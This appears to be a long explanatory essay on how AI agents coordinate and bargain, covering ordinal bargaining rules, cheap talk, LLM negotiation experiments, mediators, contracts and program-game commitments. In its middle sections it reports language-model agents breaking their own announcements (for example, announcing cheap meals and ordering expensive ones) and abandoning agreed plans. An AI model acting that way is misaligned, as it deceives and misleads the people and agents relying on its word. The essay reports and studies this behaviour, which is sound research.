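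If the reference point is 0 for both players, DR gives them 90% and 100% of their possible advantage, so the team selects it. But Row can guarantee 9 by playing D. If that is Row's reference point, DR gives Row no advantage, and the team selects UL, which gives Row 10 and Column 1. If Row uses a reference point of 0 for both players while Column uses the payoff each player can guarantee, Row plays D and Column plays L. Column then gets nothing, although both players use the same formula.

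### Why two agents cannot split a continuum by rankings alone

So far the agents have chosen from a short list of plans. Rankings provide much less guidance when the agents can divide something in any proportion. *An ordinal solution to bargaining problems with many players* (Safra and Samet, 2004) describes Lloyd Shapley's 1969 result that no rule for two agents can at once be efficient, treat the agents alike and depend only on their rankings.

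For example, suppose Row and Column are dividing one unit of money, and both get 0 if they disagree. Their payoffs, *x* and *y*, are the amounts they receive, so the efficient outcomes are those where *x* + *y* = 1. A rule that treats them alike selects (1/2, 1/2).

We can describe the same preferences with different numbers by replacing *x* with *x*² and *y* with 1 − (1 − *y*)². Each new payoff rises with the original, so each agent still prefers more money to less. If the agents divide all the money, then *y* = 1 − *x*, and the new payoffs are *x*² and 1 − *x*², which still add up to 1. If they waste some of it, the new payoffs still add up to less than 1. The disagreement payoffs are still 0, so in terms of payoffs this is the same bargaining problem.

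The equal division, however, now has payoffs of (1/4, 3/4). A rule that uses only payoffs must still select (1/2, 1/2), because the set of possible payoffs has not changed. Those payoffs now correspond to about 71% of the money for Row and 29% for Column, so the rule selects a different division even though the agents' rankings are the same.

An ordinal rule must therefore select a point that does not move when we change the numbers. On the efficient line, this requires *x*² = *x*, so *x* must be 0 or 1, and one agent gets everything. Safra and Samet list only two other solutions that meet this requirement. One is the disagreement point, which wastes all the money, and the other gives each agent the whole amount, which is impossible.

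A rule can avoid Shapley's result by using information other than payoffs. The rule "give each company half the money" selects the same division whichever numbers describe the companies' preferences. Shapley's result rules out deriving such a division from rankings, but two agents can still agree on it because money has an obvious midpoint.

Finite lists are exempt for another reason. If the possible shares for the haulier are 20, 50 and 80, the plan that gives it 50 stays in the middle however we change the payoff numbers, as long as we preserve their order. Such a rescaling can't move one plan into another's place, as it can on a continuous line. But the middle depends on which plans are on the list. If the companies add 60 and 70, the middle share becomes 60, just as adding delivery hours moved the compromise.

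### How a third agent helps

With three agents, even a continuous problem has an ordinal solution that is efficient and treats everyone alike. Suppose the haulier, the warehouse and a shop divide one unit of money, so the efficient payoffs satisfy *x* + *y* + *z* = 1. If we replace *x* by its square, we must also change *y* and *z* so that the total stays at 1 however those two agents divide the rest. No such changes exist, because the total stays at 1 for every division only if we multiply all three payoffs by the same number, and that number must be 1. We therefore can't move the solution by rescaling payoffs, as we could with two agents.

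The Shapley-Shubik rule turns this rigidity into a solution. It starts with everyone at their disagreement payoff. It then looks for a new set of payoffs such that, if any one agent stays at the old level and the other two move to the new one, the result is exactly efficient. It repeats this step from the new payoffs, and so on. Kıbrıs (2004), in *Nash Bargaining in Ordinal Environments*, works through the case of dividing one unit:

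| Step | Old level | New level | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 1/4 + 3/8 + 3/8 = 1 |
| 4 | 3/8 | 5/16 | 3/8 + 5/16 + 5/16 = 1 |

Each level approaches 1/3. Every step depends only on which combinations of payoffs are efficient, so rescaling an agent's payoffs rescales every point in the sequence in the same way. With three agents, each step also has exactly one solution.

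The same procedure never settles with two agents. If one stays at 0, the other must move to 1, so the new level is 1 for both. If one then stays at 1, the other must move to 0. The level therefore alternates between 0, where neither agent gets any money, and 1, where each gets all of it. These are the useless solutions on Safra and Samet's list.

Kıbrıs proves that the Shapley-Shubik rule is the only ordinal rule for three agents that is efficient, symmetric and satisfies a weakened form of independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under the weaker axiom, removing plans must leave the solution unchanged only if the efficient points used to construct it remain. When three agents divide a single good such as money, the rule gives them equal shares, regardless of how much each values an extra unit.

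With four or more agents, a step can have several answers. Safra and Samet extend the rule by taking each agent's lowest payoff among these answers while the sequence is below the efficient surface, and each agent's highest payoff while it is above. The extended rule is still ordinal, efficient and symmetric.

Vidal-Puga (2015), in *A non-cooperative approach to the ordinal Shapley-Shubik rule*, shows that three self-interested agents could reach the rule's solution by bargaining. Two of them exchange offers, and the third can replace one who refuses. When the two reach a provisional agreement, the third makes a counter-offer to one of them, and an agent left out of a deal can usually ask for another round. With only one round, the first proposer and the third agent each get half in equilibrium, and the other agent gets nothing. With two rounds the shares are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and with three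 they are 3/8, 1/4 and 3/8. The shares approach equality as rounds are added. To rule out other equilibria, Vidal-Puga must assume that agents prefer to finish early and that the third agent breaks certain ties against the first proposer.

A third agent helps only if it has a stake in the outcome. The haulier and the warehouse still have a two-agent problem if they add a mediator who wants none of the money.

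### When fallbacks are private

Even if two agents want to take into account how strongly each prefers one plan to another, they may be unable to do so without sometimes failing to reach a deal. *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (van Damme and Lang, 2024) considers agents who know each other's payoffs from every agreement but not from disagreement. Both know that some agreement is better for them than none.

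In one example, two people must agree on which of them gets an indivisible dollar, or each gets 25 cents. They can use a lottery. If they knew how much each disliked risk, the standard bargaining solutions would give the more risk-averse person a better chance of winning, because that person finds 25 cents for certain more attractive. If risk attitudes are private, an efficient procedure that treats the two alike must always use a fair coin.

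The problem of dividing 100 shows why. Under the Nash standard, a haulier that claims a fallback of 40 instead of 10 gets 15 more. If the companies always reach a deal, the haulier never has to use its real fallback, so it loses nothing by exaggerating. Whether their real fallbacks are good or bad, all hauliers prefer whichever report brings the largest share. To make honesty worthwhile, the procedure would have to attach some risk of no deal to high claims, which would make it inefficient.

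This argument is straightforward if each fallback is independent of the other. If they are correlated, the warehouse's fallback contains information about the haulier's, and a procedure might use it to catch liars. Van Damme and Lang show that this does not work if the efficient payoffs lie on a straight line, as they do when the agents divide money and care only about the expected amount. We can then scale the payoffs so that they always add up to 1, which makes reporting a game in which one agent's gain is the other's loss. In such a game, each agent has a strategy that guarantees it a certain amount on average, and the two amounts add up to 1. An agent can use that strategy whatever its fallback is, so it never expects less than this amount. It cannot expect more either, because the other agent would then get less than its own guarantee.

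The result has conditions. It assumes that every combination of possible fallbacks has some chance of occurring.

| Efficient payoffs | Fallbacks | Must an efficient procedure ignore them? |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Independent or correlated | Yes |
| Bent line | Independent | Yes |
| Bent line | Correlated, one agent has at most two possible fallbacks | Yes |
| Bent line | Correlated, both agents have three or more | Not always |

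"Ignore" means that an agent's expected payoff does not depend on its fallback, though the outcome can still vary from case to case. With more than two agents, correlated fallbacks can affect expected payoffs even on a straight line. The same is true with two agents if the procedure allows a small chance of disagreement.

The result concerns only how good or bad each agent finds disagreement. It does not require agents to ignore how strongly they prefer one agreement to another, which they already know in this model. In the dollar example this distinction makes no difference, because each person prefers winning the dollar to disagreement and disagreement to losing, and the 50/50 lottery depends only on these rankings.

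Requiring agents to gain equally over their private fallbacks can prevent many deals that would benefit both. Van Damme and Lang prove that if the fallbacks are independent, a procedure that equalises the agents' expected gains must choose disagreement except possibly when both agents have their lowest fallback. In the same problem, splitting the money equally always produces a deal if half is better than every possible fallback.

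### Plans that are stable whatever the payoffs

A rule for selecting a plan is of little use if the agents then have a reason to abandon that plan. *The Complexity of Computing Robust Mediated Equilibria in Ordinal Games* (Conitzer, 2024) studies when agents can be sure that a plan is stable from the agents' rankings of outcomes alone.

Small errors about payoffs can make coordination fail. In one of Conitzer's examples, two players can reach an equilibrium that pays 8.5 and 9 on average. If four of the first player's payoffs rise by 0.1, that equilibrium disappears and only one that pays 7 each remains. If the players have different versions in mind, both may get 0. The rankings are the same in both versions, so players who relied only on rankings would tend to choose the safer equilibrium, which pays 7 each.

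Conitzer considers settings where agents can punish a defector, such as a game that patient agents repeat indefinitely or a game with a mediator that acts for everyone who agrees to take part. A proposed equilibrium specifies a pattern of play, which may rotate between several outcomes, and a punishment for each agent that departs from it. The equilibrium is robust if no agent would gain by departing under any payoffs consistent with the rankings.

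To check this, take any outcome and ask how often the agent gets that outcome or a better one. The pattern of play must do at least as well as every possible deviation, for every outcome. We can apply the test to turn-taking in Bach or Stravinsky. Suppose Column punishes Row by always playing S:

| Row's situation | Gets its favourite plan | Gets its favourite or second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Takes turns | 50% | 100% |
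| Deviates and always plays B | 0% | 0% |
| Deviates and always plays S | 0% | 100% |

Turn-taking passes this test for Row, and for Column with the roles reversed. It is therefore stable in both the symmetric and the asymmetric game, and in any other game with these rankings. Always playing B, always playing S and every other rotation between them are also stable. The agents can therefore tell from the rankings that any of these plans will last, but not which one to choose.

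Some games have no robust equilibrium. Conitzer gives an example in which one player tends to want a match and the other a mismatch:

| | Column plays L | Column plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays U | 4, 1 | 2, 3 |
| Row plays D | 1, 4 | 3, 2 |

Only the order of each player's payoffs is certain. Column may care about nothing except avoiding UL, which it can do by always playing R, so the plan can never include UL. For the same reason, it can never include DL, Row's worst outcome. Neither player therefore ever gets its favourite, and a punishment that gave a player any chance of its favourite would be too weak. So Column must punish Row by always playing R, and Row must punish Column by always playing U. But Row can respond to R with D and be certain of its second-best outcome. The plan would have to give Row at least as much, which rules out UR. Column can similarly respond to U with R,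 which rules out DR, the only outcome left.

If each agent has a complete ranking of the outcomes, a computer can find a robust equilibrium, or show that none exists, by solving a linear program of manageable size. It can also do so efficiently when the agents know only some of each other's comparisons. The problem becomes intractable in the worst case if they know logical conditions instead, such as "the haulier either prefers 6 to 7 or prefers 8 to 9".

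### What a ranking rule secures and what it presupposes

A ranking rule can get the haulier's and the warehouse's agents to choose the same plan. If every plan on the menu is an equilibrium, it can also ensure that neither agent will abandon the chosen plan alone. Neither result requires information about what an hour's delay costs either company.

To get this far, the companies must already have agreed on one menu of plans, including when two similar hours count as separate plans. They must also treat dominated plans and ties in the same way, and know each other's true rankings. It helps to settle the menu before anyone can work out whom it favours, since adding two delivery hours can help a company as much as winning an argument.

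The companies must also accept that the rule may overlook large gains. Suppose *a* is worth 100 to Row and nothing to Column, *c* is worth nothing to Row and 100 to Column, and *b* is worth 1 to each. Fallback bargaining selects *b*, although tossing a coin between *a* and *c* would give each an expected payoff of 50. The companies could add the coin toss to the menu. Both would rank it second, so the rule would select it. But how a company ranks a gamble reveals something about how strongly it prefers one plan to another. With enough gambles on the menu, the rankings reveal each company's cardinal payoffs, and the companies can again disagree about which standard of fairness to apply to those payoffs.

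## Does negotiation give AI agents a joint plan that they keep?

Two companies have to negotiate before they can adopt a ranking rule, so their agents might as well negotiate the schedule itself. Language models can do this by exchanging messages in ordinary language. Game theorists call such messages cheap talk if they bind nobody and don't directly affect payoffs.

### Why talk helps, and why it may not be enough

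Suppose only Row can speak in Bach or Stravinsky, and it announces that it will play B. If Column believes this and plays B, Row does best to play B too, so the announcement is self-committing. It is also self-signaling, meaning that Row wants Column to believe it only if it is true. If Row intended to play S, convincing Column that it would play B would leave them mismatched. Lo (2007) explains in *Language and Coordination Games* that the economist Joseph Farrell thought an announcement was believable if it was self-committing, while Aumann required it to be self-signaling as well.

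Column could still ignore Row. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, point out that treating talk as meaningless is always consistent with rationality, because nobody has a reason to speak truthfully to a listener who pays no attention. They think people who share a language rarely behave like this, and instead start from the literal meaning and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

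One-way talk should therefore settle which plan the agents follow, but the economist Gary Charness notes that the outcome depends on who speaks. If both agents speak at once, each can announce the plan it prefers.

Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, showed that talk brings only partial coordination when the players' interests conflict even a little. Crawford (1998), in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*, describes Farrell's model. Both players announce a plan at the same time. If the plans match, the players follow them, and otherwise they announce again. If they run out of rounds without a match, they play the mixed-strategy equilibrium.

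We can work this out for payoffs of 3 and 2. Let *v* be what each agent expects if the announcements clash, and *a* the probability that each announces its favourite. Row expects 3(1 − *a*) + *va* from announcing B and 2*a* + *v*(1 − *a*) from announcing S. These are equal when *a* = (3 − *v*)/(5 − 2*v*). Starting from the mixed equilibrium, where *v* is 1.2, and working backwards gives:

| Rounds of talk | Chance that an agent first announces its favourite | Chance of a match in the end | Expected payoff |
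|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 48% | 1.20 |
| 1 | 69% | 70% | 1.75 |
| 2 | 84% | 78% | 1.96 |
| 3 | 96% | 80% | 2.00 |

More rounds of negotiation add almost nothing to each agent's expected payoff. With more chances to agree later, each agent loses less by insisting on its preferred plan now, so its expected payoff never rises above the 2 it gets by giving way. If the agents let a shared coin flip choose the plan, each would expect 2.5.

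Experiments with people are consistent with this. In *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game*, by Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, one-way messages worked best. Two-way messages led to more conflict but still helped, and three rounds of them worked better than one. *Communicating in a Coordination Game with Private Information*, by Cabrales, Drouvelis and colleagues (2025), studied a version in which players did not know each other's preferences. About 80% of players reported their own preferences truthfully, and payoffs were again higher with one-way messages.

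### From talk to a shared plan

In these models, agents that have matched their announcements do what they announced. Real agents must also find out what plans are possible and remember what they agreed. The philosopher Michael Bratman's account of shared intention helps to separate these tasks. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (2020) explains that people who share a cooperative activity must each be committed to it, and that their individual plans must fit together but need not be identical. Two people who both intend to paint a house do not yet have a shared plan if one plans to paint it all red and the other all blue. Likewise, the haulier and the warehouse do not yet have a shared plan if both intend to make the delivery but at different hours.

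The 2026 conference paper *When Plans Collide* draws on Bratman to divide joint planning between language models into three stages:

1. The agents learn what they need to know about each other.
2. They commit to one shared plan instead of two parallel ones.
3. Each agent carries out its part.

It reports that agents who could find the best plan alone consistently failed to reach it in pairs, with characteristic failures at every stage.

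*Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* gives detailed results from a game of this kind. Two agents buy resources from a common pool to complete private projects, such as one that turns 3 wood and 2 stone into 50 points. The agents exchange up to five messages each, then choose their purchases separately. If their combined requests exceed the pool's supply of any resource, both get nothing. Each game has four rounds.

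The researchers varied how far the agents' goals conflicted. At one extreme, both agents could earn as much as each would with the whole pool to itself. At the other, the best joint reward was only half the sum of those two amounts. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash played 720 games in all possible pairings. The researchers used only problems that every model had solved alone, with full information and in a single attempt.

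The table shows how pairs did with and without messages. "Share earned" means their joint reward as a percentage of the best possible one.

| Best joint reward, relative to the two solo maximums | Share earned without messages | Share earned with messages | Rounds within supply without messages | Rounds within supply with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 56.8% | 87.2% | 61.5% | 91.2% |
| 80% | 29.0% | 75.3% | 33.0% | 81.2% |
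| 50% | 18.0% | 63.2% | 21.8% | 69.5% |

Talking helped at every level of conflict, but pairs that could talk reached the best joint reward in only 70% of rounds when their goals were compatible and 33% when their goals conflicted most.

Under the strongest conflict, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini together earned 79.8% of the best joint reward, compared with 63.7% and 68.2% for pairs of the same model. The mixed pair gained more from avoiding disasters than from finding better plans. It asked for too much far less often, but it reached the best joint plan in only 34.4% of rounds, slightly below the 38.4% for two copies of GPT-5 mini.

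### Where the plans break down

At the first stage, agents share too little. They disclosed something about their projects in 56% of rounds, based on a language model's labels of the transcripts. Some pairs avoided the subject by dividing resources equally. Suppose the pool holds 6 wood and 6 stone. One agent needs 4 wood and 2 stone to earn 50, and the other needs 2 wood and 4 stone. Both can complete their projects if each takes what it needs, but neither can if each takes 3 wood and 3 stone.

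Agents requested equal quantities of a resource in 12.5% of rounds, and about half of those rounds had a suboptimal joint reward. A suboptimal joint reward does not always mean that both agents did worse than they would have under the best plan, because it measures only their total. Claude Sonnet 4.5 pairs requested equal quantities most often (15.9% of rounds), and GPT-5 mini pairs did so least often (10.7%).

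To test how much missing information mattered, the researchers showed Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini each other's projects before they talked. Suboptimal equal splits fell from 5.0% to 1.7% of rounds, and the pair earned 85.3% of the best joint reward, up from 79.6%. However, the pair did not reach the best plan more often (50.0%, compared with 52.9% without this information).

The second stage explains part of the remaining gap. Agents often settle on a plan before comparing it with alternatives. In 12.9% of rounds, one agent told the other what to take, usually in the first message. In opening rounds, partners followed about a fifth of these proposals exactly, although neither side knew enough to judge them. Pairs that stayed within supply but missed the best reward repeated the same purchases 29% of the time. For Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, seeing each other's projects raised this figure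 from 23% to 47%. They seem to have stopped looking for a better plan.

Agents also rarely took turns getting the higher reward, though doing so could have settled many of their conflicts. Among pairs that faced the same projects throughout, the higher reward switched from one agent to the other between successive rounds in only 16% of cases, and kept switching through all four rounds in 2%.

Some negotiations never produce a plan. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Temporal Awareness Failures in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), GPT-5.1 agents closed 4% of deals when they knew the overall time limit but received no updates. Telling them the remaining time at each turn raised this to 32%. When the limit was a number of turns instead, the models closed at least 95%. An agent that bargains well may therefore miss a deadline because it cannot tell how much time has passed.

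At the third stage, agents fail to do what they agreed. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, pairs asked for too much in 15.7% of rounds, and the labelling model found an abandoned agreement in 42% of those. Sometimes an agent proposed a division, then worked out its purchases from scratch without mentioning the proposal. In other cases, the proposer noticed a more rewarding option after its partner had accepted, and took it. The labels are approximate, since the researchers checked them against human judgments in only 40 rounds and found moderate agreement for most.

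Breaking an agreement in this game is usually a mistake even for a selfish agent. If the agreed plan uses up the wood and one agent takes more, both get nothing. The same is true of breaking an agreement in Bach or Stravinsky, so a threat of punishment adds little. The agent needs to apply its agreement when it acts. When agents could see each other's projects, abandoned agreements fell only from 14.8% to 13.8% of rounds.

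The researchers did not test pairs of people. None of the three models was a flagship, so stronger models may do better. *PieArena* (2026) found that frontier agents negotiate as well as MBA students, based on 167 human negotiation sessions at an elite business school and over 25,000 sessions between AI agents. It also tested software that helps an agent track its partner's preferences and plan each round. Better bargaining should help with the first two stages, but an agent that gets a good deal can still fail to carry it out.

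### Messages in Bach or Stravinsky

A simple choice between two plans lacks some of the complications of projects and resource pools. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) extended *FAIRGAME* by letting each agent send one message before every move. In Bach or Stravinsky, choosing the same plan paid one agent 10 and the other 7. GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick played in English, Arabic and Vietnamese, again as "cooperative" and "selfish" agents.

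On average, agents coordinated worse when they could exchange messages. Over ten rounds, GPT-4o agents went from almost complete mismatch to moderate coordination without messages, but improved only slightly with them. Llama agents improved a little without messages and got slightly worse with them. The effect on Llama agents also varied by language. They earned as much or more with messages in Vietnamese, but often did slightly better without them in English and Arabic.

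These results are unstable, with only ten runs per setting and wide margins of error. Buscemi and colleagues measured the messages' length and vocabulary but not what the agents proposed, so we can't tell whether both agents announced their own favourites, as in Farrell's model, or failed to act on what they had said.

Talking can help agents much more when they want the same outcome. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, had four agents play a Stag Hunt, in which everyone does best if all hunt a stag together, but an agent that hunts it without the others does badly. Letting each agent send a single word raised cooperation from 0% to 48.3%. One word can be enough to reassure the other agents, but it doesn't settle which plan to follow when they prefer different ones.

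### When agents read an announcement differently

Agents from different companies may also disagree about what an announcement means. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play ten rounds of six games. In each round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced an action to the group and then chose what to do. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick.

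The clearest differences appeared in the Diner's Dilemma, where five diners split a bill equally. Ordering the expensive meal is better for each diner whatever the others order, but each earns only 2 if all order it, compared with 3 if all order the cheap one. A single Llama agent among four GPT agents earned 0.82 on average, while the GPT agents earned 2.37. Among four Claude agents, the Llama agent earned 0.02 and the Claude agents earned 2.62. These gaps appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten.

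Shi and colleagues conclude that Llama treats announcements as commitments, while GPT and Claude treat them as nonbinding. When the others announced cheap meals, Llama ordered cheap ones and the others ordered expensive ones. But groups made up only of Llama copies announced expensive meals and then ordered cheap ones in nearly every round, so Llama may simply tend to order cheap meals whatever anyone announces.

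How often the models did what they announced also depended on the game. In Weakest Link, where the reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, Claude never broke an announcement when playing with copies of itself. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, where one agent must accept a loss to save the group and each would prefer that another did, Claude broke 62% of its announcements.

Payoff gaps between models were much smaller in coordination games than in the Diner's Dilemma. A diner who trusts a false announcement pays part of the liar's bill, but an agent that breaks its word in a coordination game often loses too. None of the six games was Bach or Stravinsky, where agents could face another problem if they interpret announcements differently. Suppose both agents announce their favourite plans. If one treats announcements as binding and the other ignores them, the first gives way and they coordinate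 on the second agent's plan. They mismatch if both treat announcements as binding, because each gives way, or if both ignore them.

### Bargaining over road space

*Sharing the Road* (Zhou, Chen and Li, 2026) shows how much an agreement can depend on the agents' instructions. One agent represented self-driving vehicles and the other human drivers. Each claimed a share of the road, and they had a deal as soon as their claims added up to no more than 100%. They had five rounds, and each round of delay reduced the value of any outcome by 10%. If they never agreed, each side got a share in proportion to its traffic.

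Both agents ran on Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google. The researchers told each one either to take as much road as possible or to seek a fair division:

| Agents told to be fair | Reached agreement | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 31.9% | 3.8 |
| Human drivers' agent | 54.8% | 2.8 |
| Self-driving vehicles' agent | 83.7% | 1.8 |
| Both | 99.3% | 1.1 |

Fair agents agreed almost every time, but they often claimed too little of the road. Only 73% of their deals used more than four-fifths of it, compared with 98% of deals between aggressive agents. As with the equal splits in the resource game, the agents accepted an easy agreement without checking whether they could do better.

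The aggressive agents had the most trouble when each side had the same amount of traffic. They agreed in only one of 15 such negotiations, compared with 35% of the other negotiations. A 50–50 split seems the obvious agreement when traffic is equal, and the fallback would impose it anyway. Agreeing to that split at once would have given each side 0.5, whereas by the fifth round half the road was worth only 0.5 × 0.9⁴, or about 0.33, to each.

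In one failed negotiation, the self-driving vehicles' agent lowered its claim from 85% to 65% over five rounds, but the human drivers' agent raised its claim from 30% to 50%. The increases cancelled out the concessions, so the two claims added up to 115% in every round.

More information did not always help. When the agents also received facts about traffic and safety, agreement fell from 70% to 55% in the setting where only the human drivers' agent was fair. That agent was still trying to be fair, but it claimed more road on the grounds that people react more slowly. The study used one small model and three trials per setting. It tested only whether the agents reached agreements, not whether they kept them, because the settlement took effect automatically.

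### Contracts, mediators and repeated play

If talk alone is unreliable, developers can change the game the agents play. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways to do this. Under repetition, the same agents meet again and can respond to each other's past actions. Under reputation, partners change, but each agent sees a record of its new partner's behavior. A mediator is a third party that acts for every agent that delegates to it, following a plan all the agents know in advance. A contract makes agents pay each other depending on what they do.

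In CoopEval's Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and its partner gets nothing. Suppose a contract makes a lone defector pay its partner 2. The defector then keeps 1 and the partner gets 2, so an agent always gets 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. A mediator can achieve the same result without payments. It cooperates for both agents if both delegate to it, and defects on behalf of an agent that delegates alone.

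Tewolde and colleagues tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, in four social dilemmas. In the table, 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which models with higher payoffs become more common.

| Device | Average payoff | Payoff after successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
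| Reputation | 0.23 to 0.32 | not measured |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Reputation worked worse when agents saw more of the record, including how their partner's earlier partners had behaved.

These games test whether agents can resist the temptation to defect, so the scores do not measure how well the same devices would settle a dispute over which plan to follow. CoopEval's one coordination game was a Stag Hunt, in which the players agree on the best outcome. Even there, contracts did not solve the coordination problem for the two weakest models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, perhaps because the contracts were too complicated for them.

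The theory applies only in part. Tewolde and colleagues prove that if some outcome is better for everyone than an equilibrium of the original game, then contracts, mediators, sufficiently long repetition and a form of reputation with detailed records can each support that outcome. In Bach or Stravinsky, both B and S are better for both agents than the mixed equilibrium, so the theorem covers both plans and doesn't determine which one to choose.

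CoopEval's procedure for choosing a contract or mediator might help more. Each agent proposes one, everyone votes for all the proposals they approve of, and a random draw breaks ties. If Row and Column each propose their favourite plan and approve only their own, the draw works like the shared coin. They might still reject the result, although agents usually accepted the winning contract in the social dilemmas.

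Contracts could also change the dispute in the asymmetric game. If the agents play B and Row transfers 1.5 to Column, each ends up with 2.5. No plan could achieve both the highest total and equal payoffs without a transfer. But the agents must be able to transfer payoffs, and they still have to agree on the amount. Any transfer between 1 and 2 leaves both at least as well off as playing S, so they may argue about the amount instead of the schedule.

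Once both agents have delegated to a mediator, it carries out the plan itself, so neither agent can forget its part. But someone still has to tell the mediator which plan to choose. Cao, Liu and Han (2026) identify this as a general weakness of systems with several language models, whose developers specify what information the agents share but not which convention they should follow. The agents can then switch back and forth between conventions.

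In *Learning to Mediate Equilibrium Selection in LLM Games*, Liu, Riemer and colleagues trained a mediator to make this choice from experience. They rewarded it only for how well the group did, and it had no access to the agents' internal workings. It learned to intervene in games where the agents had trouble coordinating and to stay passive when they managed alone. In classic two-player games, it did better than never intervening or always intervening, and about as well as middling hand-designed mediators. But it worked poorly when the agents' prompts differed from those it had trained with, which is a serious limitation if each company writes its agents' prompts.

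Training a mediator on the group's welfare also sets a standard of fairness. If welfare means the total payoff, the mediator is indifferent between the plans in the symmetric game and always favours B in the asymmetric one. The warehouse could then expect 1 from every delivery and might prefer a mediator with a different goal.

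## What can agents secure when they follow different norms?

The haulier might accept only a mediator that maximises the total payoff, while the warehouse might accept only one that protects the worse-off side. But neither company gains from a truck waiting at a closed dock. They could keep their demands and agree only on what happens if those demands clash. Researchers have worked out how agents could do this if they can make binding commitments and inspect each other's commitments.

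### Programs that read each other

In a program game, each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the other's code and returns an action in the original game. A player can therefore commit to an action on condition that the other player has made a suitable commitment.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a well-known program for the Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both suspects submit this program, both stay silent and get a payoff of 6. If one submits a different program, that suspect gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch.

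Conditional commitments help less in Bach or Stravinsky. The companies could both submit "play B if the other program is identical to this one", or both submit a version that plays S, but they still disagree about which to use.

### How commitments can clash

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives an example in which two AI assistants schedule a meeting. Slot 1 gives them payoffs of 3 and 1, slot 2 gives 1 and 3, and slot 3 gives 1 each. If they choose different slots, there is no meeting and both get 0. Suppose each side expects the other to submit a program that demands its own favourite slot but yields to a program that never yields. Each side's best response is then to submit a program that never yields. If both do so, both get 0.

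Delays in checking commitments create a similar danger. A 2026 research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a London research group that studies conflict between AI systems, describes two AI systems that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource. Each needs time to verify the other's commitment, so both may lock in these incompatible demands before either discovers the clash. Each could instead promise to withdraw its demand if it discovers a clash, but the other could exploit that promise by demanding more. Each may therefore prefer a commitment it can't withdraw.

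*A high-level model of AI bargaining*, a 2026 essay, divides bargaining into the periods before and after both agents know which program the other has chosen. In the first period, an agent can commit to part of its strategy, such as never accepting less than half, and decide the rest later. It can also stop receiving news of the other's commitments, so that the other can't influence it by committing first. But if both agents stop receiving news, they may both commit to high demands without knowing what the other has demanded.

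### Improving on a clash without settling the dispute

A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves every agent at least as well off, whatever their original strategies, so no agent has to estimate who would have won the original dispute before accepting it.

Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the idea with two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each country appoints a representative, who can demand the desert or refrain, with or without an army. Having an army is better whatever the other side does, so both representatives would normally raise one. The table shows the countries' payoffs:

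| Choices | Both have armies | Neither has an army |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only the first demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The countries can tell their representatives to raise no army but to treat both demanding the desert unarmed as if it were war, at −3 each. The representatives then face the same problem as before, so we can expect them to make the same choices. If both demand the desert, the countries now get 1 each instead of −3, and nothing else changes. Each country makes its instruction conditional on the other giving a matching one, since an unarmed country would otherwise be open to invasion.

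The argument assumes that representatives never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. It also depends on the representatives still bargaining as if a clash meant war, because they would have less reason to avoid a clash if they knew it was harmless.

Simulated conflict works in a similar way. The agents make their usual demands, but if bargaining fails, they accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest that two sides could hold a lottery for a disputed territory, with each side's chance equal to its chance of winning a real war.

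Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* proposes another method, which is to give an agent an extra goal that serves as a decoy. Suppose the haulier's agent cares about a worthless token slightly more than it cares about the trucks. An extortionist now does better to threaten the token. The agent concedes as often as before, but if the extortionist carries out the threat, no truck is damaged.

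*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) tests ways to give language models a surrogate goal, which acts as a decoy for threats. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) and software that guides the model through three steps were about equally good at making models respond to threats against the decoy much as they respond to ordinary threats. However, fine-tuning and simple prompting caused strong unwanted changes in other behavior for some models and tests.

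### How renegotiation works

DiGiovanni and colleagues build a safe Pareto improvement into the programs themselves. Each company first writes an ordinary program that makes its demand. It then places this inside a renegotiation program, which works as follows:

1. The program checks whether the other side has also submitted a renegotiation program. If not, it runs its own ordinary program.
2. If so, it works out what the two ordinary programs would do against each other.
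3. Each side has a set of outcomes that it would accept instead, all at least as good for both sides as that result. The program compares the two sets.
4. If the sets overlap, a shared selection rule picks an outcome from the overlap, and both programs carry it out. If they don't overlap, the original result stands.

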